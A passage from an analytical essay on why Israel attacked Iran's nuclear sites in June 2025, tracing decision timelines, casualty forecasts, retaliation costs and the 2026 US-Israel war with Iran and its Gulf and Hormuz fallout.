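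Rescuing aircrew also became less dangerous, at least along the first part of the route. Before December 2024, Assad's army or an Iranian-backed militia might have captured an Israeli pilot who came down in Syria, and rescue helicopters would have had to fly past hostile missile batteries. With those batteries gone, helicopters could wait closer to Iran, though the flight to reach a crew near Tehran or Natanz would still have been long and dangerous. Israel did not need to attempt such a rescue in June, but it had to consider the possibility when deciding whether to attack.

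Between Syria and Iran, the aircraft also had to cross Iraq, where the United States had forces. After the October attack, Iran's General Staff accused the American military of giving Israel the airspace it used. Even after Assad fell, Israel's route therefore still depended partly on Washington tolerating the flights.

### What Israel caused and what it only used

The removal of the aerial threat over Syria gave Israel a safer route to Iran, which made an attack less risky. The BESA Center writes that this removal "strengthened Israeli resolve" to attack, but a safer route does not necessarily change a government's resolve.

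Israel gained access to the targets partly through its own attacks, which had disabled Iran's S-300s, hit the border radars and bombed Syria's air defences. It had also badly damaged Hezbollah, which had fought to keep Assad in power. This helped the rebels overthrow him, although Israel had attacked Hezbollah for other reasons. Israel benefited too from problems it had not caused. The war in Ukraine left Russia less able to save Assad, as it had before, and made it harder for Iran to replace its S-300s. Iran had also failed to connect its own radars properly.

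It is less clear whether Israel chose its October targets with a later attack in mind. The strikes were a response to Iran's missile attack, and Israel had reason to disable the S-300s first to protect the aircraft it sent to bomb missile plants near Tehran. Yet Yoav Gallant, then defence minister, said within days that the damage put Iran at a "huge disadvantage" in any future Israeli attack. In November the military began compiling its list of targets for a campaign in Iran. Israel's leaders at least understood quickly that the raid had made a much larger attack easier, and they expected Iran to rebuild its defences if they waited too long.

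## From the order of November 2024 to the attack of June 2025

By the end of October 2024, Israel had disabled Iran's best air defences and killed most of Hezbollah's leaders, yet it waited another seven and a half months to attack Iran's nuclear sites. The Jerusalem Post reports that senior officials wanted ceasefires with Hezbollah and Hamas before they risked a long exchange of missiles with Iran. Netanyahu also doubted that President Biden would help defend Israel after an attack on the nuclear programme. The ceasefire with Hamas began on January 19, 2025, the day before Trump took office. Israeli officials were almost sure that Trump would accept an attack by the middle of the year, so they saw no need to hurry. The military also did not yet have a plan it believed in.

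### The order and the plan

Ynetnews' *Netanyahu* reports his statement during the June war that he had told his security chiefs in November 2024 to eliminate Iran's nuclear programme, because he expected the collapse of Iran's alliance to push it towards a bomb. Anonymous officials broadly confirm this. *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, a Washington Post reconstruction by Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet, describes a general order that autumn to prepare for a strike. A senior official quoted in Israel Hayom's *This was the moment Israel decided to strike Iran without US support* adds that Israel was to prepare whether or not the United States took part.

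The order to prepare did not commit Israel to an attack. Netanyahu and Barak had reportedly given a similar order in 2010, and no attack followed. According to The Jerusalem Post, intelligence and air force officers met for ten hours at the end of November to look for a way to cripple Iran quickly, and about 120 soldiers and officers then worked on the problem. They first looked for one "centre of gravity", a target so important that Iran could not fight on without it. In January they thought they might have to tell the government that they could not achieve a quick victory. By February or March they had started planning to hit many kinds of target at once, including missiles, air defences, commanders and communications. The plan was ready in April.

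Accounts of when Israel's leaders decided to use the plan differ by months. The BESA Center dates the decision to late 2024 and says that the attack was to come no later than the first half of 2025. Ilnai writes that by December top officials were debating only when to attack. Sources told Shih and colleagues that officials had decided by March to strike by June at the latest, with or without the United States. The Jerusalem Post, however, reports that until early May Israel's leaders were still choosing to leave the nuclear programme alone.

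American intelligence noticed the preparations from late 2024 and warned that Israel would probably strike in the first six months of 2025, according to Shih and colleagues. This makes it unlikely that Israeli officials invented the early dates afterwards, though officials have a reason to make a decision look early and firm after a successful war.

### Trump's sixty days

On April 7, Trump told Netanyahu at the White House that the United States would negotiate directly with Iran. Trump had reportedly given Iran 60 days to reach an agreement, and by the BESA Center's count that deadline expired on June 12. Netanyahu said the attack was originally set for late April but that circumstances prevented it. Shih and colleagues attribute the delay to Trump's talks with Iran.

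*Operation Rising Lion* (Wald, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a different account, based on interviews with Israeli commanders by JINSA, an American think tank that favours close ties with Israel. The commanders said that Israel had never planned to attack in April or May, that June had looked best from the start, and that some capabilities they needed became available only days before the attack. The accounts may differ because Netanyahu was describing the earliest date he had asked for, while the commanders were describing the first date on which they could carry out the whole plan.

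The talks stalled over enrichment. Iran insisted on continuing to enrich uranium to low levels and offered to store its advanced centrifuges rather than destroy them. Israeli officials told The Jerusalem Post in April that they dreaded what Trump might accept, and that some remarks by his envoy, Steve Witkoff, sounded like a return to the 2015 deal. Another round of talks was due on the weekend of the attack, so diplomacy had not ended, although CSIS's *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran* argues that Iran walked away from the negotiations.

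News reports from the weeks before the attack are poor evidence of what Trump wanted. According to Ilnai, Netanyahu's office began feeding Israeli journalists stories of a quarrel with Washington in late May, so that Iran would think an attack was unlikely. One story said that two senior Israelis were flying to Washington in a desperate attempt to stop a deal, when they were discussing final preparations for the strike. Ilnai's sources say that Trump took part in the deception. The Jerusalem Post nonetheless reports that he would have preferred more time for negotiations and asked Israel to hold off.

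Netanyahu seems to have settled on the date before his cabinet voted. On June 9 he told Moshe Gafni, an ultra-Orthodox politician without security clearance, that the attack was coming, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Israel National News. Ultra-Orthodox parties were then threatening to bring down his government. The cabinet approved the plan by a show of hands on the night of June 12. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff, later said in a speech reported by Israel National News that the pilots were already in the air when he and other commanders reached their bunker.

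| Date | Event | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Military begins planning a campaign | Anonymous officials |
| November 2024 | Netanyahu orders preparations | Netanyahu; anonymous officials |
| By March 2025 | Decision to strike by June, with or without the United States | Anonymous officials |
| April 7 | Trump tells Netanyahu about direct talks | Public meeting; press accounts |
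| Late April | First target date | Netanyahu; commanders deny it |
| June 9 | Netanyahu tells Gafni of the attack | Newspaper investigation |
| June 12 | Cabinet approves the attack | Zamir; leaked transcripts |
| June 13 | Attack begins | Israel's letter to the Security Council |

The documents cover only the last days. Everything before April rests on Netanyahu's word and on people who spoke anonymously.

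### Why Israel expected the window to close

One of Shih and colleagues' sources said the deadline was June because Iran would have rebuilt its air defences by the second half of the year. This is one person's account, and Iran could not easily replace its S-300s. But Iran had restored its missile production much faster than Israeli officials had predicted in October, which gave them reason to fear that its air defences would recover quickly too. Iran was also moving parts of its nuclear programme deeper underground.

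Missile production was the second reason, and Israeli forecasts of it varied widely. Netanyahu said that Iran was aiming for 300 ballistic missiles a month, or 10,800 in three years. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (Danon and Sa’ar, 2025), Israel's foreign minister gave a similar total of 10,000. American intelligence had estimated current output at about 50 a month. The Jerusalem Post cites intelligence that Iran could double its production by the end of 2025, which would mean 1,200 missiles a year if it started from 50 a month. Wald and colleagues give a goal of over 1,000 a year, but they also say that the stock could grow from 2,000 to more than 8,000 in two years, which would require about 3,000 a year.

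The lower figures are more plausible because they start from what Iran was already producing. They would still have worried Israel, which was already short of interceptors. Iran had about 2,500 missiles at the start of the war, so another 1,200 in a year would have increased its stock by almost half.

Israel's own preparations also gave it a reason to attack soon. Mossad had smuggled drones and missile launchers into Iran, which made an attack easier, but Iran could find them if Israel waited. Officials told Shih and colleagues that this risk affected the date of the attack but not the earlier decision to carry it out. Israel had faced the same kind of pressure nine months earlier with the pagers in Lebanon.

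Israeli commanders told Wald and colleagues that they feared Iran would attack first. Intelligence suggested that Iranian officials were debating whether to fire 700 to 1,000 missiles at Israel, and the commanders worried that such an attack would destroy runways and aircraft. Israel counted only about 350 Iranian launchers, so most would have had to fire two or three times while Israeli aircraft hunted for them. If Israel's leaders believed this intelligence, Israel's attack was partly pre-emptive. But they had been planning it since October, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they thought on June 13 that an Iranian attack was imminent.

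Diplomatic and military schedules mattered too. In The Jerusalem Post's view, the real deadline was October 2025, when the power to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran was due to expire. Israel also expected to lose a close partner when General Michael Kurilla, the American commander for the Middle East, retired. He had helped Israel make war plans that spring.

The nuclear programme had no such clear date. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium had grown by half in three months, and on June 12 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran replied that it would open another enrichment plant. Intelligence agencies disagreed about Iran's weapons research, but *Netanyahu ignores war’s toll, but what did intelligence say* (Eichner, 2026) notes that the public intelligence showed a serious risk rather than an assembled bomb. Israel claimed that Iran had almost reached a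 point of no return, which The Jerusalem Post calls at least partly spin. Israel's window for a low-risk attack was closing faster than Iran was known to be approaching a bomb.

### The value of waiting from April to June

The value of waiting, W in the rule set out earlier, was high in April because an agreement might remove the danger, the United States might attack Iran itself, and Israel could use the time to finish its preparations. If Iran's air defences were going to stay weak until the second half of the year, Israel would lose little by waiting until June.

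In the earlier invented example, the attack was worth 35 and removing the danger was worth 100. If the talks had a 10 percent chance of removing the danger by mid-June, and Israel could otherwise attack then on the same terms, waiting was worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 35, or 41.5. That is more than the 35 from attacking in April, so Israel should have waited. Attacking in April would also have angered Trump, who had just announced the talks. If this raised the political damage from 10 to 30, the attack was worth 15 in April, and the case for waiting was much stronger.

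In June the calculation changed. If another six months would have let Iran repair its defences enough that an attack was no longer worthwhile, Israel should have waited only if it saw more than a 35 percent chance that a deal or an American strike would remove the danger in the meantime. Even a certain deal might not have justified waiting if it was weak. For example, if Israel's leaders assigned a value of 30 to an agreement that let Iran keep its centrifuges, they would have preferred the attack.

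They may have undervalued such a deal. The Jerusalem Post suggests that even a mediocre agreement could have bought Israel time. Danny Citrinowicz, a former head of the Iran desk in Israeli military intelligence's research department, told Shih and colleagues that Israel should have given diplomacy a chance. After the attack, he said, Israel no longer knew where Iran's enriched uranium and centrifuges were, whereas an agreement would have left fewer unknowns.

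The possibility of an American strike also gave Israel little reason to wait. Trump had not promised one, and Israel did more to bring it about by attacking than it could have by waiting. Bob's *Israel's target bank in Iran expanded after US showed interest* cites defence minister Israel Katz as saying that Trump decided to join on June 18, the sixth day of the war. The Times of Israel's *Trump finalized Iran attack plan last Wednesday* gives the same date and reports that the decision followed intense lobbying by Netanyahu. By then Israel had removed many of the obstacles to an American strike. If Israel had waited, Trump would have had to start a war with Iran rather than join one that was going well.

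### The twelve days

The attack began at about 3 a.m. Israeli time on June 13. About 200 fighter jets in the first waves used more than 330 weapons against over 100 targets, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The strikes killed Iran's three most senior military officers and several leading nuclear scientists. Israel destroyed 30 air-defence batteries on the first night, according to Ilnai's sources.

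Iran took 18 hours to fire its first missiles, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran's next war could hit Israel faster than ever* (2026). Two members of the Revolutionary Guard Corps told The New York Times that Iran had planned to respond with 1,000 missiles. ISW's *Iran Update Special Report, June 14, 2025, Morning Edition* (2025) reports that it fired far fewer because Israel had hit the launchers and silos Iran meant to use.

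Israel later widened its attacks to include fuel depots, the state broadcaster, police headquarters and the entrance to Evin prison, where Iran held dissidents. The Yeshiva World's *May God Help Us* describes leaked transcripts of Israeli cabinet meetings in which ministers discussed how to destabilise Iran's government and kill Khamenei. American bombers struck Iran on June 22. Iran replied with a brief salvo at an American air base in Qatar, reportedly after warning Washington, and a ceasefire took effect on June 24.

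The BESA Center says Israel had planned for a war of 7 to 13 days and counted on American participation to persuade Iran to stop. The war lasted 12 days, within the planned range.

### Forecasts and losses

The highest casualty forecast comes from a document of the cabinet meeting that approved the war. It estimated 800 to 4,000 Israeli deaths, depending on how long the war lasted and how many launchers Israel destroyed, and forecast more than three weeks of fighting. *War goals extend beyond nukes?* (Shehadeh, 2025) reported these estimates for the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI on the third day of the war. The document is not public, but other evidence also suggests that Israel expected many deaths. The leaked transcripts mention hundreds of projectiles landing, with dozens of accurate strikes on civilian areas. According to *Israel's critical failure in its war with Iran* (Peleg, 2025), a senior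 officer said after the ceasefire that the military had prepared for hundreds of deaths.

After six days, when about 25 people had died, The Jerusalem Post wrote that the harm so far might be half of the military's worst case. That doesn't fit a worst case of 800 deaths, unless the paper's comparison covered only those six days or counted damage as well as deaths.

| | Expected or planned | Result |
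|---|---|---|
| Crewed Israeli aircraft lost | A few, which the air force commander would accept | None |
| Iranian ballistic missiles | 1,000 in Iran's planned first reply | About 550 in the whole war |
| Hits on populated areas | Dozens | At least 31 |
| Deaths in Israel | Hundreds, or 800 to 4,000 | 28 to 31 |

Most of the figures on the war's results come from Fabian's *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting*. Iran launched around 1,000 drones, one of which hit a populated area. Israel lost two drones. Israel estimated that it had destroyed about 1,000 missiles and about 250 launchers, two thirds of Iran's total.

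Israel's defences stopped 86 percent of the missiles, according to Alma Research's *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front*, or around 90 percent by the military's figure. The military was roughly right to expect dozens of hits on populated areas, but it overestimated how many people they would kill. Alma Research counted only eight missiles that killed anyone. Military officials quoted in Ynetnews' *IDF* gave much of the credit to people following safety instructions.

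Israel was also lucky that more people did not die, because many had no proper shelter. The government approved money to repair public shelters only a week into the war. One hit in the town of Bat Yam killed ten people, and a few more like it could have doubled the death toll. Peleg's figures imply one death for every 17 Iranian missiles, compared with one civilian death for every 680 or so rockets and missiles that Israel's other enemies had fired since October 2023, which makes Iran's missiles about 40 times as deadly.

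The forecast of Israeli deaths was high, and it matters more than the actual toll in judging the decision. In 2012, IBTimes UK's *Israeli Strike on Iran Nuclear Plants 'Would Kill 500 in Month-Long War'* reported a minister's estimate of 500 deaths, and The Jerusalem Post's *Ministers told 300 at most would die in Iran attack* described a worst case of under 300 deaths in three weeks. If the cabinet document is genuine, ministers in 2025 approved a war they expected to kill more Israelis than the war their predecessors had rejected. The older estimates may have been too low, since officials who favoured an attack had reason to play down its toll, and Iran had far fewer missiles then. Even so, Israel's leaders did not expect a war with almost no casualties. Hezbollah's defeat had removed the threat of thousands of rockets a day from Lebanon, but Iran's own missiles had become more dangerous.

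Iranian missiles damaged 2,305 apartments and left 13,197 people homeless, according to Alma Research. Ynetnews' *War with Iran costs Israel nearly $1 billion daily, ex-defense official says* reports a former defence official's estimate that the war cost Israel almost $1 billion a day, which would come to nearly $12 billion for the whole war.

CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory* cites reports that the United States fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 SM-3s. At the prices given earlier, the SM-3s alone cost $800 million to $1 billion. The THAADs were nearly a quarter of all the Pentagon had ever bought, according to The War Zone's *150 THAAD Ballistic Missile Interceptors Fired By U.S*. At that rate, all the THAADs ever bought would last about seven weeks.

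*Casualties of the Twelve-Day War* gives two death tolls for Iran, both about 40 times Israel's. Iran's Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans Affairs counted 1,060 deaths. HRANA, a US-based organisation, counted 1,190, including 436 civilians and 435 military personnel, and could not confirm the status of the rest.

### What needed American bombers

Israel did serious damage at Natanz without American help. On the first day its aircraft destroyed the above-ground plant where Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent, along with the site's power supply. The IAEA later found signs of direct hits on the underground halls. Israel also struck centrifuge workshops, the conversion and metal plants at Isfahan, and the unfinished reactor at Arak.

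Israel's bombs could not reach Fordow. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that its GBU-28s can get through about 100 feet of earth, and Fordow was reportedly almost three times as deep. An official told the cabinet on June 12 that Fordow would be destroyed "only if the U.S. attacks it". Ministers approved the war that night without an American promise to attack Fordow, which suggests that they thought the war worthwhile even if the site survived, or that they expected Trump to join once it had started.

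On June 22, six American B-2s dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs on Fordow, and a seventh dropped two on Natanz. An American submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. Satellite images cannot show the damage underground, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks the bombs probably wrecked or severely damaged the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz.

Netanyahu declared on June 24 that Israel had removed two threats of annihilation, one from nuclear weapons and one from 20,000 ballistic missiles (*Statement by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu*, 2025). His own military estimated that Iran still had 1,000 to 1,500 missiles and about 100 launchers. Iran had also held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the war. A senior Israeli official later said that some of it had survived at Isfahan, too deep for even American bombs to reach. The official was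 not worried, because he thought Israel would almost certainly notice any attempt to dig it out and could then attack again.

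## Whether retaliation stayed cheap: the war of 2026

Iran's missiles killed about 30 people in Israel in June 2025, though the Israeli military had prepared for hundreds of deaths. Iran may have been too weak to do more harm, or it may have chosen not to, in which case it could do far more damage in another war. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, and its leaders now had much less reason to hold back.

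### Why the attack came in February

Israel and the United States said they wanted to change Iran's regime and hit its nuclear and missile programmes, according to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026). Regime change had not been an official aim in June 2025. Brewer's *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* attributes the new attack to Iran's weakness after the June war, widespread protests in early 2026 and concern that Iran was rebuilding its forces.

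The rebuilding gave the attackers a reason to hurry, as it had in 2025, and the protests made the government look easier to overthrow. *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Trump and Netanyahu thought Iran was weak enough for air power alone to remove the missile and nuclear threats and break the government's ability to repress its people. There were good reasons to doubt this. The House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) notes that Iran's security forces had stayed loyal during the January protests, and Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he did not believe in "regime change from the skies".

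The exact date depended on where Iran's leaders would be. Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* reports that the first strikes targeted Khamenei, his sons and several gatherings of senior officials, including a routine Saturday meeting. The planners had originally chosen February 21, also a Saturday, but bad weather and coordination problems delayed the attack. The weekly meeting can explain why the attack came on a Saturday, but not why the two governments went to war. During the extra week, intelligence officials grew nervous that Khamenei would move to an underground bunker, but he did not, and the strikes killed him.

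The delay also left time for another round of talks in Geneva on February 26. The Americans proposed that Iran stop enriching uranium for ten years and then keep only a symbolic capacity, with free American fuel for its civilian needs. Iran refused. One Israeli official told Axios that the talks were meant to pass the time until the attack, but another said they were genuine, and two American officials denied they were a ruse. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, had reported significant progress before Trump said he was "not thrilled".

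### Iran's retaliation

Iran fired about 650 missiles at Israel in the 40 days before a ceasefire on April 8, or 16 a day, compared with 46 a day in the June 2025 war. The daily number fell from about 90 on the first day to between 10 and 15 within weeks. Israel's defences again stopped about nine in ten. Most of the missiles had cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and are especially dangerous to people outside shelters. The deadliest hit, on a shelter in the town of Beit Shemesh on March 1, killed nine people.

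Iran did much more damage elsewhere. It immediately attacked all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman. Britain's foreign secretary told the House of Commons that Iran had fired more than 900 missiles and 3,000 drones at 13 countries by March 17 (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 17th March 2026*, 2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026) counts more than 6,700 drones and missiles fired at the six Gulf states by May 17, nearly half of them at the UAE. Air defences stopped the vast majority. About 28 non-Americans died in the six countries, roughly one for every 240 weapons fired. The report calls the damage to bases used by American forces considerable, but the Pentagon has not published a full account.

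The economic damage was far greater. One consultancy estimated that by early April Iran had destroyed more than $25 billion worth of oil and gas infrastructure in the Gulf. That figure excludes lost sales and is about twice the estimated cost to Israel of the whole June 2025 war. A March attack on Ras Laffan, Qatar's main liquefied natural gas plant, removed about 17 percent of the country's export capacity, or 3 percent of the world's supply. The Middle East Institute's *MENA Energy Recap Q1 2026* (2026) cites early estimates that Qatar would lose $20 billion a year in revenue and that repairs would take years.

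Iran also stopped almost all shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between the Gulf and the open ocean. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day, a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade, passed through it. Energy exports from Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain effectively ended. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could still send some oil through pipelines that avoid the strait.

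On March 2, Hezbollah fired on Israel in support of Iran, and Israel responded with air strikes and a ground invasion. Reuters' *Factbox-Costs to Lebanon of latest Israel-Hezbollah war* (2026) gives Lebanon's official toll as 3,783 dead by June 14, slightly more than in all of the 2023–24 war. The figure includes civilians and fighters. At least 28 Israeli soldiers had died in Lebanon, and Hezbollah's attacks had killed four Israeli civilians.

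| | June 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles fired at Israel | About 550 in 12 days | About 650 in 40 days |
| Deaths in Israel from Iran's attacks | 28 to 31 | 24 to 28 by late April |
| Attacks on Gulf states | One salvo at a base in Qatar | More than 6,700 drones and missiles by May 17 |
| Strait of Hormuz | Open | Almost all shipping stopped |
| Hezbollah | Stayed out | Joined on the third day |
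| Deaths in Iran | 1,060 to 1,190 | 3,468 by late April |

### Weakness against Israel, restraint in the Gulf

Iran's weakness seems to explain most of why its retaliation did limited harm to Israel itself in 2025. In 2026 Iran had every reason to hurt Israel as much as it could, yet it killed no more people there in 40 days than it had in the 12 days of the 2025 war. Analysts at JINSA suggested that the United States and Israel had destroyed up to three quarters of Iran's launchers, including some that Iran had rebuilt since June 2025. Iran may also have been saving missiles for a longer war, or the deaths of its commanders may have disrupted its attacks. Even so, there is little sign that Iran could have fired much more at Israel in June 2025 but chose not to.

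*Iran Conflict and the Strait of Hormuz* (Ratner, Brown and colleagues, August 2025) noted that Iran did not appear to have tried to disrupt Gulf shipping during the June war, and that it was unclear "whether Iran was unwilling or unable to do so". The 2026 war largely settled the question. Marine Link's *Hormuz Crisis Signals New Era of Risk for Gulf Energy* (2026) concludes that Iran has shown it is both able and willing to close the strait.

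Iran is unlikely to have acquired that ability between the two wars. It had launched around 1,000 drones at Israel in June 2025, and could have aimed some of them at tankers and refineries closer to home. Israel also directed most of its campaign that month at the missiles that could reach Israel. Iran's shorter-range missiles could not, but they could reach targets across the Gulf. An estimate of Iran's strength based on its attacks on Israel would therefore have missed much of the damage it could do.

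Hezbollah's return to the war supports both explanations for why it stayed out in June 2025. It joined two days after Khamenei's death, which fits Blanford's view that Iran was saving it for a more serious threat. By then it had also had time to rearm, so weakness may have been part of the reason it stayed out earlier. When it fought, it killed far fewer Israelis than the hundreds or thousands forecast before September 2024. Israel had greatly reduced the harm Hezbollah could do to it, but Hezbollah was still willing to fight.

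### Why Iran stopped holding back

Brewer argues that Iran kept its replies limited in 2024 and 2025 because it believed that the United States and Israel could win a conventional war and threaten the regime's survival. That belief restrained Iran only while it thought American and Israeli aims were limited. In 2026 it was fighting for survival and became "far less restrained".

A threat to do something worse stops deterring a government once the worst is already happening. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran's leaders face a limited attack. They think a limited reply leaves them with a 5 percent chance of losing power, while an all-out reply would provoke a larger war and raise the chance to 30 percent, so they should hold back. Now suppose that the attackers are trying to overthrow them. A limited reply leaves a 60 percent chance of losing power, but an all-out reply might do the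 attackers so much damage that they stop, which lowers the chance to 50 percent. Iran's leaders should now retaliate with everything they have, even though their weapons are the same in both cases.

An all-out reply also harmed Iran. It sells its own oil through the Strait of Hormuz, and attacking its neighbours gave it more enemies. Iran attacked even Gulf states that had urged Trump in January not to use force and had reportedly refused to let the United States use their airspace for an attack. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have since reportedly carried out strikes on Iran, and the UAE has stopped trying to improve relations. A government that expected to survive would have had good reason to avoid such a reply.

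Other changes could also explain why Iran behaved differently in 2026. The United States was in the war from the first day, but American involvement alone was not enough to make Iran attack the whole region. When the United States joined the war of June 2025, Iran answered with a single salvo. The choice of a new supreme leader cannot explain the first attacks on the Gulf, which began before Khamenei's son succeeded him.

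Iran may simply have learned from June 2025 that restraint would not protect it from another attack, and that explanation is harder to rule out. Its leaders may also have misread their enemies in the earlier war. Brewer notes that they could reasonably have seen a threat to the regime when Israel killed Iran's top commanders and Netanyahu called on Iranians to stand up to their government. If they did not see one, as Mansour and Azizi's sources said, Iran's restraint depended on what its leaders believed, which Israel could not fully control.

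In the rule for deciding when to strike, the harm from retaliation, R, therefore depends on how much damage the target can do and how much of that ability it decides to use. Suppose, with invented figures, that Iran could do 100 units of damage in the first war and used a fifth of that ability, making R 20. If later attacks reduced its ability to 60 but it used nine tenths of it, R would rise to 54. Retaliation can thus do more harm even as the target grows weaker. An attacker with larger aims may gain more if it succeeds, but it also gives the target more reason to use whatever it has left.

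Iran's retaliation killed few people in Israel, while Gulf states lost oil and gas plants and people around the world paid more for energy. An Israeli government could still reasonably consider the harm to Israel small. The United States had more to lose, because Iran was attacking its bases, its allies and the oil trade.

### The June agreement and the fighting since

The April 8 ceasefire, mediated by Pakistan, did not end the contest over Hormuz. On April 13 the United States began blockading ships bound for Iranian ports. Israel and Hezbollah also kept fighting, despite a separate truce in mid-April. In early June, Iran attacked Israel in reply to Israeli strikes in Lebanon. It was risking another war to protect Hezbollah, which it had relied on for its own protection before 2024.

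Asharq Al-Awsat's *Why Iran Risked an Attack on Israel* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Iran's new rulers concluded from the war that forceful retaliation had allowed them to survive and given them leverage over stronger enemies. They cannot be sure that retaliation is why they survived, because bombing alone might not have brought down a government whose security forces were still loyal. But if they do believe it, an attacker has to plan for the possibility that even a limited strike would now provoke a much larger response than Israel faced in June 2025.

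On June 14 the United States and Iran announced a memorandum of understanding meant to end the war. It included a ceasefire in Lebanon that would have protected Hezbollah from Israeli strikes, according to Ebrahim and Lister's *Why is there fighting in Lebanon?* (2026). Within a week, continued fighting there was threatening the agreement. The nuclear dispute that had led to both wars remained unsettled. The Straits Times' *US, Iran talks conclude in Doha, focused on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported in early July that negotiators were still discussing shipping and money, and that Iran planned to charge ships a toll from mid-August.

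On July 10, Trump declared the ceasefire over but said talks would continue (The Straits Times, *Trump*, 2026). By late July, the United States had resumed attacks to end Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz (AFP, *Iran says progress in Oman talks on Strait of Hormuz management*, 2026). In September, negotiators in New York discussed a deal in which Iran would reopen the strait and the United States would lift its blockade (The Straits Times, *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, 2026). They had not reached a deal by early December.

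On December 1, Trump said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer." Iranian officials said that if Iran could not export oil, nobody in the region would, according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026). The same day, the United Nations accused Israel of war crimes and crimes against humanity in Lebanon, and Hezbollah of war crimes. Israel rejected the report as biased. Hezbollah is also under pressure at home, where thousands of its supporters protested against a government decision to take legal action over the group's smuggling, according to Critical Threats Project's *Iran Update, December 1, 2026* (2026).

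Iran's hold on the strait has weakened but not ended. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that the United States claims to have guided more than 4,000 commercial ships, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude oil, out of the Gulf in recent months. Before the war, that much oil passed through the strait in about 100 days. The American blockade has turned back at least 163 vessels and is hurting Iran's economy. Iran still insists on seven conditions for reopening the strait, and British maritime monitors recorded five attacks on tankers in the region between December 4 and 6.

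The two sides still exchange strikes but have not returned to the intense fighting of the war's first weeks, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran therefore seems to be limiting its retaliation again, whatever lesson its rulers drew in June, though it may also have fewer weapons left. It could soon face a larger attack, since Trump has said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it has a new government.

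## Changed resolve or lower costs: four explanations of the 2025 attack

Between 2012 and June 2025, every part of the rule for deciding when to strike shifted in favour of attacking Iran. Israeli aircraft could reach the nuclear sites more safely, Hezbollah could do less harm, Iran had come closer to a bomb, Trump had replaced Biden, and Israel had lived through October 7. Because all these changes favoured an attack, we can't tell from the attack alone which of them mattered. We can learn more from the occasions when Israel held back, because by then some of these conditions had changed and others had not.

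| Occasion | Reaching and destroying the sites (A and p) | Expected retaliation (R) | Washington (P) | Iran's programme (B) | What Israel did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Few tankers, no bomb for Fordow | Hezbollah and Iran's missiles, both feared | Opposed | No uranium enriched to 60 percent | Prepared, did not attack |
| April 2024 | S-300s working | Hezbollah intact, Iran's missiles inaccurate | Opposed | Uranium for several bombs, first signs of new weapons research | Hit one S-300 radar |
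| October 26, 2024 | S-300s working until that night | Hezbollah leaderless but still firing | Opposed | Research continuing | Hit air defences and missile plants |
| The weeks after it | Sites open to attack | Hezbollah firing until November 27 | Opposed, but Trump due in January | Iran reportedly exploring a crude bomb | Prepared and waited |
| June 2025 | Sites open, Syrian airspace clear | Hezbollah weak, but hundreds of Israeli deaths forecast | Trump preferred talks but did not stop it | Stock of 60 percent uranium up by half in three months | Attacked |
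| February 2026 | Sites open | Iran's missile force smaller, Gulf states exposed | Joined from the first day | Badly damaged, Iran rebuilding | Attacked |

Resolve is missing from the table because nobody can observe it directly.

### Lower costs of access and retaliation

The simplest explanation is that Israel attacked because, after 2024, its leaders expected to lose fewer aircraft and face weaker retaliation. On this account, they had wanted to attack for years, but fear of heavy retaliation and aircraft losses had stopped them. In the rule, A and R fell and p rose, while the government's aims and resolve stayed the same.

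Netanyahu had plainly wanted to attack, but the risks of a strike were not the only obstacle. An interviewee in KQED's *Remaking the Middle East* recalls that in 2012 officials were also arguing about whether Iran was then building a bomb. Some of them may have opposed a strike because they thought the danger was still too small, in which case a safer route to Iran would not have changed their minds.

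The evidence that costs fell is strong, and Israel's own abilities had improved too. Matan Kahana, a member of parliament and former air squadron commander, told Shih and colleagues that new software and weapons now let pilots carry out dozens of strikes at once, which they could not do even a few years earlier.

There is also good evidence that Israel's leaders acted because of the lower costs. Cabinet support for a strike grew after Iran's setbacks in 2024, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Jerusalem Post. In December 2024 Gallant, whom Netanyahu had dismissed as defence minister, said the October raid had created "a window to act against Iran", The Jerusalem Post reported. Around the same time, American intelligence concluded that Israel was considering an attack because it saw an opportunity in Iran's weakness, according to GZERO Media's *Israel weighs Iran strikes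 but Trump will make the final call*. Shih and colleagues, who interviewed officials and advisers in both countries, found that opportunity drove the decision more than any new intelligence about Iran rushing to build a bomb.

The forecast of Israeli deaths fits this explanation less well. If the cabinet document is genuine and ministers believed such forecasts, they expected more deaths in 2025 than in 2012, so something besides the prospect of less harmful retaliation must have made them willing to attack.

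### Higher stakes from weapons research and missiles

One Israeli official told Shih and colleagues that Israel attacked out of necessity, because Iran might rush to build a bomb without Israel noticing. The official agreed that there had been no better time to attack, since Iran and its allies had never been weaker, but added "that's not enough for us to operate".

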